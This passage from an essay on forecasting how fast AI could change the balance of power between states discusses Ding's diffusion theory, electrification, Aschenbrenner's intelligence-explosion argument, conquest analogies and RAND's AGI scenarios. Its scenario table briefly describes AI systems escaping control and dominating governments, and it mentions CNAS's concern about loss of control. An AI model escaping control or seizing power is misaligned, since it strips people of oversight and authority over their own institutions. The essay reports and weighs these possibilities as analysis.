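The delays seem to shrink, but this depends on the starting dates. Counting from the first electronic computers in the 1940s would roughly double the last figure. The table also covers only economic change. The United States had the world's largest economy for about 70 years before it became the leading military power in the 1940s, largely because it had not wanted a big army. Forecasts of military power should therefore allow for a second delay, between economic and military leadership, though it could be much shorter for a country that already has large armed forces, as China does.

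Ding also tested part of his theory statistically on a much larger group of countries. He found that countries that trained software engineers better also tended to use computers more widely between 1995 and 2020. The test is useful because it includes countries other than the great powers, but it doesn't examine whether wider computer use makes a country more powerful. Wider computer use could also have led countries to train more programmers, rather than the training leading to wider use.

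### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David explained why electricity was slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations.

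Most of the difficulty was in the design of the factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed their machines close together on several floors. If the shaft stopped, so did every machine attached to it. The first owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before.

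The larger gains came after owners gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work, shut one down without stopping the others, and build lighter, single-storey factories. But these changes usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still made money. Architects and managers also had to learn how to design and run the new factories. Cheaper electricity and heavy investment in new plant made the change worthwhile in the 1920s. David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in that decade.

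David was himself forecasting by analogy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about electric motors, and that computers could still raise productivity later. Five years after his paper, American productivity growth rose sharply, though it slowed again about a decade after that. This is one of the more successful forecasts by historical analogy, and it worked because offices, like factories, had to reorganize before they gained much from new machines.

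In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag has fallen over time, from more than a century for steamships to about 15 years for personal computers.

The 45-year average is a bad forecast for the great powers because it includes many poor countries that adopted late. It also measures when a country first uses a technology, which can be long before most of its firms do. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling behind in how intensively they use them. This supports Ding's view that a country can have a technology for years without gaining much from it.

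Opposition also delays the spread of new technologies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad cite Comin and Hobijn's estimate that the effect of lobbies equals about half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Companies that own the old equipment have good reason to ask their government to block its replacement, as they did against railways and ride-hailing apps.

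### How armies and navies adopted electricity

Ding and Dafoe traced the military use of electricity from the middle of the nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio, and instruments that helped battleships aim their guns at long range, rather than the electric weapons many people had expected. A magazine in 1911 described a future in which, by 1950, invisible currents would blow up the enemy's ammunition stores. Even the pioneers did not adopt the main innovations widely until shortly before 1914, and radar became important only in the Second World War. Electricity also helped indirectly, by making mass production possible. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in that war, more than Britain and Germany combined.

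The US Navy could have begun to use radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard their own ships. Armies found it hard to keep electricians. Shortly before the First World War, private employers paid electricians about $100 a month, two and a half times what the US Army paid a sergeant with similar skills. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts but eventually switched to the alternating current that civilian power companies used, because a separate system cost too much to maintain.

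Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces gain most from a general-purpose technology when a strong civilian industry supports them. They test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was eager to use electricity. It paid for research, trained scientists, and jammed Japanese radio signals as early as 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on imported parts, which it could not replace when the First World War cut off supplies. One of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones, and German forces intercepted Russian marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 men. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so Ding and Dafoe infer that general backwardness does not explain its failure with electricity.

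Submarines are an imperfect control in this comparison because they ran on electric motors and batteries under water, which made them partly an electrical technology. Choosing Britain as the case also favors the argument. Germany had a stronger electrical industry, yet British codebreakers did better than German ones in the naval war, partly because Russia had recovered a German naval codebook and given Britain a copy. Civilian industry clearly helped, but luck and good organization also mattered.

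Horowitz puts more weight on money and organization. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* he draws on adoption capacity theory, according to which an army's ability to adopt an innovation depends on its cost and on how much the army would have to change. Cost depends partly on whether the army can buy the hardware commercially or needs a purely military design. Change is harder if the innovation disrupts what the army regards as its main task or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots. Expensive innovations that require little reorganization tend to favour rich, established powers. Cheap innovations that require a lot of reorganization can favour newcomers, who have fewer habits to give up.

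Horowitz thought that commercially driven AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, but Ding and Dafoe think it could reinforce the existing ranking, since the leading militaries may also have the strongest AI industries to draw on. Who gains may depend on how AI is used. A small state can buy drones that recognize targets, much as Russia could build good submarines, but it would find it harder to use AI throughout its supply, repair and intelligence services, because that would take skilled people in every branch.

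Ding and Dafoe suggest that if military AI follows the pattern of electricity, its substantial effects could take until around the 2050s to arrive. They count from the early 2010s, when breakthroughs came in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Other scholars had expected such effects within ten or twenty years. The estimate depends heavily on the precedent, because a delay of 25 years, as with computers, would end in the late 2030s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electricity is a single case and that some AI systems can act autonomously, which electricity cannot.

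### AI as a normal technology

The best-known modern version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually while people stayed in control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption hardly moves, so a steep rise in test scores is weak evidence that the economy is about to change.

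Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Experiences like this give hospitals a reason to go slowly even after the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the electrification of factories, and expect AI's main economic effects to take decades.

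The essay leaves out military AI, which is an important gap for forecasts about world politics. It does so because much of military AI is secret and the pressures are different. A hospital loses little to its competitors by waiting for more tests, but a government that fears an attack may decide that waiting is the greater risk, and no outside regulator can make it wait.

In a follow-up in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. That November they published a joint article with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into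 use soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but their forecast of slow change now explicitly depends on it not happening.

### Objections to Ding's theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable published in the journal *Asia Policy* in October, reviews Ding's book and includes his response. Daniel Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he thinks Ding's theory works mainly in hindsight. A government can't use it without knowing which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose. If green energy spreads more widely than AI, for example, a country might need different institutions.

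Ding replies that researchers can identify such technologies early, for instance by counting how many fields use related terms in their patents. This may help, but the choice can be hard even in hindsight. His doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidates for the first industrial revolution, and concentrates on iron. Even with two centuries of hindsight, historians could reasonably choose differently.

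There are also only three cases, and Ding developed his theory while studying them. He told a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied the three industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found that the evidence went against the standard account. Good theories often start this way, but the cases used to develop a theory cannot also serve as an independent test of it. Even if they could, a theory with an even chance of fitting each case better than its rival would fit all three better one time in eight.

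In *Research*, Ding describes a 2023 article in which he uses the early postwar Soviet Union and the United States in the second industrial revolution to argue that spreading inventions matters more than making them. The Soviet Union shocked America with Sputnik but was poor at getting new methods into ordinary factories. For example, Soviet engineers were among the pioneers of continuous casting, a cheaper way to turn molten steel into slabs, but in the late 1980s the country still made less than a fifth of its steel that way, while Japan made more than nine tenths.

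David Kang, another reviewer, doubts that computers explain Japan's failure. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. He also blames politics, since Japanese governments avoided reforms and the public seemed fairly content. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger. He writes that in the first half of the 1990s, its GDP per person peaked at around 85 percent of America's and its total GDP reached 71 percent.

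These two figures cannot use the same measure. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent of American income per person would give it only about 40 percent of American GDP. The 71 percent reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s. After adjusting for price differences, Kang seems right that Japan had little chance of becoming the larger economy, which makes the case a weaker test of either theory. The case is still useful on a narrower point, because Japan's income per person stopped catching up even though the country led in several new industries.

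Drezner also complains that the theory contains no politics, and Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask why some countries develop better skill infrastructure than others. Ding agrees that this needs more work. He suggests that decentralized education systems may respond faster when employers need new skills. He also thinks policies to spread a technology are at a political disadvantage, because their benefits go to many scattered groups, which find it harder to organize than a single favoured industry does.

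The distribution of power between states also affects how fast technology spreads. Milner and Solstad studied 20 important technologies in nearly 160 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. They argue that this is because stronger competition makes it more dangerous to fall behind, so leaders become more willing to overrule the interests that oppose change. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten.

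Milner and Solstad explain why many countries adopt technology faster in some periods, but they do not try to explain why one country adopts it faster than another. If all the rivals speed up together, their ranking may stay the same. Threats also cannot explain America's rise before 1914, because it was probably the safest of the great powers. But power is less concentrated now than in the 1990s, so AI may spread faster than the computer did, even if it is just as hard to adopt.

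### Ding on the United States and China

In his response to the reviewers, Ding writes that the United States is "well positioned" to win the competition to spread AI. He thinks American policymakers are too concerned with keeping the newest inventions from China because they accept the leading-sector theory. He would rather they trained more engineers, and he warns against turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI talent. On this view, building a two-year lead in AI models is the wrong goal.

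Ding has argued since 2023 that China is much better at inventing than at spreading inventions. In an article that year, he divided the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th in the world on innovation but only about 47th on diffusion. Early evidence from AI fits this pattern. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI wrote about 30 percent of new American code on the website GitHub by the end of 2024, against 12 to 24 percent in China and four other countries. In an unpublished paper, Ding also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military, though many in Washington consider this a Chinese strength.

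Some evidence also counts against Ding. In 2024 China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots, which suggests that it can get new machines into its factories. Kang notes that, according to Ding's own book, 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher productivity rather than extra workers or capital. Kang adds that China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's income per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's GDP is only around 65 percent of America's. But that figure uses market exchange rates, and after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is already larger than America's. Ding's point about efficiency is stronger, because even with the adjustment China produces only about a third as much per person as America.

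## Could AI change the strategic order faster than earlier technologies did?

The delays that Ding describes came mostly from work that only people could do, such as training engineers, rebuilding factories and persuading naval officers to accept radio. Forecasters who expect AI to change the strategic order within a few years think AI will do much of this work. By late 2026 AI had greatly sped up research in mathematics and the search for software flaws, but it had not visibly changed which states were most powerful.

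### Why AI might break the pattern

The best-known case for fast change is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thinks "mere months" might suffice if progress were fast enough.

Aschenbrenner's main reason is that AI could do AI research. Each year, better algorithms let companies train an equally good model with about a third as much computing power, and ten years of this would be a 100,000-fold improvement. The essay's chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that once AI can do any intellectual task a person can do, which it calls *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), automated researchers could make that much progress in a year or less. A leading AI company has a few hundred researchers and engineers.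 With the chips he expected by 2027, it could run the equivalent of about 100 million automated researchers. He assumes that this roughly million-fold increase in effort would make progress only ten times as fast.

The assumption is that low because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner expects them to make fewer mistakes, choose better experiments and test ideas on small models first. He also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the leading companies' models if extra researchers speed up progress so much. One likely reason is that academics lack computing power. This supports Bradbury's objection, because automated researchers would be short of it too.

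The work left to people would also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about three times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last part of the job may be hard to automate, but expects this to delay the tenfold speed-up by only a couple of years, to 2028. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 test of six leading models on the group's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though this does not refute a forecast for 2028.

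Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares the growth of human and AI research effort across all fields. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The amount of work AI can do at a given level of ability has been growing about 25-fold a year, because each year models need about a tenth as much computing power to run and companies have about 2.5 times as much of it. If AI ever did as much research as people do, and these trends held, total research effort would grow about 13-fold in the following year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. An online summary of the paper adds that they would expect this even if computing power soon stopped growing and AI did not improve itself.

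Forethought acknowledges that technological progress does not increase in proportion to research effort. Progress should speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics.

The second reason AI could change the strategic order faster is that it can be copied. Before the First World War the US Army had to recruit and keep its electricians one at a time, but a company that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person, which would equal a million researchers. This seriously challenges Ding's theory that the supply of competent engineers limits how fast a technology spreads. If AI could do the engineers' work, a country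 with weak technical education might adopt new technology nearly as fast as one with good schools. It would need chips instead, most of which are in the United States.

Falling prices could also help AI spread. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, estimates a five- to tenfold annual fall, and cites estimates for individual mathematics tests that range from about threefold to 25-fold. After three years, a task that had cost $1,000 would cost $8 if prices fell fivefold a year, and less than 50 cents if they fell 13-fold.

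However, cheap models help followers at least as much as leaders. Many countries can soon afford the previous year's best model, though few can afford the current best. The newest models are becoming more expensive to develop. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### The arithmetic of a lead

The faster research runs, the more progress a lead of a given length represents. If the leading country's research runs at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead amounts to progress that would once have taken five years.

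| Lead | Speed-up | Gap, measured in progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 2 months | 10 times | 20 months |
| 6 months | 10 times | 5 years |
| 2 years | 10 times | 20 years |
| 6 months | 40 times | 20 years |

Aschenbrenner attributes the victory over Iraq to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If research ran ten times as fast as before, a lead of two to three years would be equivalent. For a six-month lead to be equivalent, research would have to run at least 40 times as fast. So a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, as he claims, only if research sped up much more than tenfold or a new weapon made a smaller technological gap decisive. He suggests that hacking might be such a weapon, if it could shut down a rival's armed forces.

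The gap also depends on how quickly the rival can copy. If it steals or reproduces every advance within two months, it is never further behind than 20 months of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner thinks theft is likely unless American companies greatly improve their security. He writes that someone could explain the essential methods in a one-hour call, and that a country that stole the model itself could begin its own intelligence explosion.

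The leader then has to build something with what it knows. Suppose new forces take three years to field and the rival copies the design after two months. If both countries build at the same speed, the leader has the new weapons to itself for only two months. If the rival can build them in two years and nine months, the rival has them first. The leader could keep improving the design in the meantime, but it eventually has to settle on one and build it.

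The case for a sudden shift in power is much stronger for cyberattacks than for tanks or missile defences. If a country can use a new method of breaking into networks within days, the whole 20-month gap matters immediately.

A large gap also lasts only while progress remains fast. If the leader runs out of chips or easy ideas, a rival six months behind catches up six months later, so the leader has about half a year to make its advantage permanent. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not make its advantage permanent. A state with superintelligence might do better, for instance by sabotaging its rival's research, but its success would then depend on the sabotage as well as the lead.

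### The Gulf War as a precedent

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had spent months preparing its defences. An American-led coalition beat it in 100 hours of ground fighting. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He credits the victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and sensors and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust.

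In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued instead that the technology had such dramatic effects because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Many piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed American gunners where to aim and did not stop their shells. Units also failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so attacks surprised them. At the battle of 73 Easting, a small American force destroyed much of an Iraqi brigade with hardly any losses. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis avoided their mistakes or the Americans lacked their newest equipment. Biddle concluded that neither technology nor skill alone would have produced such a one-sided result. The US Marines, many of them in older tanks, also had few losses.

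If Biddle is right, the size of a technological lead doesn't reliably predict who wins unless we also know how well the weaker side fights. Rivals can also learn, as China did when it watched the Gulf War closely and in 1993 revised its military strategy to prepare for high-technology wars. A defender of Aschenbrenner might answer that advanced AI would provide skill as well as technology, since it could plan operations and train soldiers. That is plausible, but then the Gulf War is no longer evidence for his view, because the coalition's skill in 1991 came from years of human training.

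The Gulf War is also a poor example of rapid change. The coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the region, and Iraq did not attack them while they gathered. Many of the weapons came from programmes that had begun in the 1970s. Saddam Hussein then stayed in power for 12 years. The coalition had set out only to free Kuwait, and it succeeded, but even this victory did not let it easily impose its will on Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons.

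### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country that alone had superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario project, had developed this comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that a small group with somewhat better technology and a talent for strategy and diplomacy can overthrow far larger powers within years.

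Disease and local allies were responsible for much of Spain's success in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed its new ruler and many of its defenders before the final siege. Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards in that siege but tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. An epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

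Kokotajlo replies that disease cannot explain Afonso's success, because his opponents, who also had guns, had long lived with the diseases of Europe and Asia. He also argues that recruiting allies was part of the conquerors' skill, and that a state with superintelligence might likewise exploit quarrels among its opponents. But Afonso had the smallest technological lead of the three conquerors and gained the least. Portugal came to dominate ports and sea routes without conquering the great land empires of Asia.

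Kokotajlo's three cases show that a sudden takeover is possible, but they cannot show how often an attempt succeeds, because all three succeeded. Other Spanish attempts at conquest failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, reduced Spain's large technological lead by learning to fight on horseback, and kept their independence for centuries.

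The technological gap in Mexico was also enormous. People in Europe and Asia had worked iron for more than 2,000 years, while the Aztecs had no iron. Even if technology advanced ten times as fast as it did then, a 2,000-year lead would take two centuries to build. The Aztecs also couldn't strike back at Spain, whereas China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities.

### What had changed by late 2026

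The clearest evidence of acceleration is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. Proofs need no laboratory, and computers can check many of them, so mathematics is where Forethought expected the fastest progress. The count is weaker evidence about fields that rely on slow physical tests, including most weapons research.

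General progress in AI has been fast but steady. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, while other models improved by six points a year. The rise has followed a straight line, but one would expect it to accelerate if AI were already speeding up its own development. However, a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of practical ability, so a steady rise in the score could hide growing practical effects.

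Hacking shows how long a real lead in AI can last. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found it unclear whether it was much better at finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as criminals combined automated tools with cheap downloadable models. It added that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

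Fixing software flaws has been slower than finding them. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November that a critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. A state that finds flaws quickly could therefore gain an advantage in attacking others well before it could make its own networks safe.

People have adopted AI quickly, though not always faster than earlier technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40 percent of working-age American adults were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer about the same after three. At work, however, AI spread about as fast as the personal computer had. The comparison also favors AI, because anyone with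 a phone could try ChatGPT for free, whereas a computer in the early 1980s cost thousands of dollars.

Most workers still used AI for only part of their work. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) for the think tank RAND, cites an estimate that AI helped with between half an hour and three hours of work a week in many American jobs, or at most 8 percent of a 40-hour week. It also cites a finding that AI tools raised productivity by 14 percent, but that study covered customer-support staff, whose work suits AI unusually well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for adopting and governing it.

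The economic effects are real but still fairly small. In a Stanford study from August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, a year's revenue would equal only about 0.2 percent of American GDP. Another twelvefold increase would make it a noticeable share of the economy, but the filing that disclosed these figures also showed growth slowing.

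China remains close behind the United States in AI models but not in computing power. Mahmood cites estimates that American companies' models are six to twelve months ahead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best downloadable models that run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the world's best models by a year or less. If that continues, a country that relies on having better models must keep replacing them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so the American site could run about 14 times as many copies of an equally good model. Chips would matter more than secrets if national power came to depend on how many AI workers a country can run.

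The experts consulted for RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) thought China was highly unlikely to make a major AI breakthrough, but might become better at building AI into its products, weapons and ways of working. China's models have since come closer to the leading ones than that forecast might have suggested. Ding disagrees with the experts about China's ability to put AI to use, because he thinks China is worse at spreading inventions than at making them. The evidence from late 2026 does not settle which view is right.

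### Energy, factories, testing and organizations

People who expect slower change point out that AI still needs electricity. Aschenbrenner himself expects that the largest training cluster may need 100 gigawatts by 2030, about a fifth of average US electricity generation. American generating capacity had barely grown in a decade, while China had added about as much as the whole American total. An electricity shortage would slow both countries, but it might slow the United States more and reduce its lead.

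Factories can expand quickly in an emergency. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 95,000 in 1944. But it already had the world's largest car industry to convert, and four years is a long time for a country with a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robots and produce millions of missile interceptors. For that to happen within a year or two, AI would have to speed up mining, machine-tool production and factory construction as well as robot design.

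Testing can take far longer than design. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorized it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. A perfect AI designer would have saved at most two days of those 11 months. But vaccines had usually taken many years, and governments eliminated much of that time by paying for factories before the trial results were in. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that physical research will have advanced less than digital research by 2030, but that this gap would create strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks in physical research.

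Nuclear war is the hardest case to test. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find submarines, send tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and build enough interceptors to make an enemy's nuclear forces useless. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that such an attack would be extremely complicated and impossible to rehearse under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. China has more than 600 warheads. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave at least six, and in 1962 Kennedy was unwilling to lose even a few cities.

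Fearon's argument is strong for the next few years, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain that an untried plan would work. It is weaker as a claim about all possible technologies, since nobody knows what a century of progress would bring. Fearon also accepts that AI could do great harm in other ways, for example by helping small groups make biological weapons.

Organizations may be even slower. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon was creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, and that a November 30 memo set its start date as October 1, 2027. If research ran at ten times the old pace, those ten months would bring more than eight years of progress at the old rate. An army can use new software before it has a command to manage it, but it would have trouble training soldiers or writing doctrine for a technology that changed so quickly.

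Forethought treats this delay as dangerous. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that the US government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. Technology that advances faster than institutions can adapt could therefore cause a war before it gives anyone a usable advantage.

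Politics can also delay change for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected national security to shape how Washington treated AI, but commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit that forecast. This matters for the strategic order because governments decide what to do with a lead in AI.

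### RAND's scenarios

In a RAND study, Pavel and colleagues describe eight ways in which AGI might change world politics. They reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They chose the outcomes for their importance, not their likelihood, so the fact that two favour the United States and two favour its adversaries does not show that these results are equally likely. They do not sort the scenarios by speed, but the assumptions behind each scenario suggest how much it depends on rapid change.

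| Scenario | What happens | Does it need speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI, and the United States and its allies make the best use of it | No |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity and compete for influence | No |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI becomes cheap, and companies, criminals and many states obtain it | It has to spread faster than governments can adapt |
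| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, and both powers quietly cheat | No; fast progress would leave less time for a treaty |
| The New '90s | The United States gets AGI more than a year before others and is years ahead in using it | Only if rivals can copy; strict controls could also preserve a slow lead |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China adopts AGI widely and exports surveillance systems | No |
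| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape control and come to dominate governments | Largely, though people might also hand over power gradually |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent inferiority and risks a war | No, but China has to believe that it is running out of time |

So slow progress could still change the ranking of states, as Ding also argues. Without an intelligence explosion, China could gain power over 20 years by using AI more widely than the United States. The New '90s comes closest to what Aschenbrenner hopes for. RAND compares it with American dominance after the Cold War and with Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to build, but concedes that its historical analogies are weaker here.

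The New '90s also assumes that rivals fall further behind in using AGI than in inventing it. That would be true if export controls left them without enough chips to run it. RAND says it is unclear whether a technical lead brings a geopolitical advantage, or whether a country that follows quickly could gain just as much. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks for it and show that it did them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS considers economic growth, influence over information, new military abilities, loss of control and political upheaval, and finds limits on each.

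Governments may act on an expectation of speed even if it is wrong. RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario is modeled on Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States because it expected to be weakened by economic pressure. China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and is deeply involved in world trade, which should make it more cautious. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' advice in a RAND crisis exercise depended on how much time they thought they had and whether they believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

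*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study how fear of a sudden strategic shift could lead to conflict. In the simplest version, the United States and China would both gain most from cooperation, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both end up worse off. The rivalry becomes less stable when the model includes "wonder weapons" or the chance to strike first, while including the risk that AI harms everyone can make cooperation worthwhile. These results follow from the payoffs Root assigns to each choice, so they show how conflict could arise but not how likely it is.

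Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the worst period may be a long wait in which neither side knows what the other can do, so quick and open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments skimp on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which is unlikely between two governments that each fear the other is about to win. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces in the Cold War. A country would have less reason to strike first if it could recover from sabotage and did not expect to lose everything by coming second.

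## How can a forecaster combine precedents that disagree?

A forecaster who gives equal weight to rail guns, electricity and the atomic bomb will get three very different forecasts for AI. Choosing only the precedent that looks closest ignores the evidence from the others, and the experts in Green and Armstrong's experiment did better with two or more analogies than with one. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes similar advice from Daniel Kahneman, who recommended looking at the statistics of several reference classes. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they disagree, as the precedents for AI do, "you need to do some more thinking".

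### A procedure

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, suggests how to do this thinking. Forecasters call a prediction based on how similar cases turned out an *outside view*, and one based on the details of the case itself an *inside view*. Muehlhauser recommends taking several outside views, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result if the forecaster knows something important about the case. For AI and world politics, the procedure could look like this:

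1. Choose a question with a deadline, and a test of the answer that people on both sides accept in advance.
2. For each precedent, write down the mechanism that produced its outcome, and check whether AI shares it.
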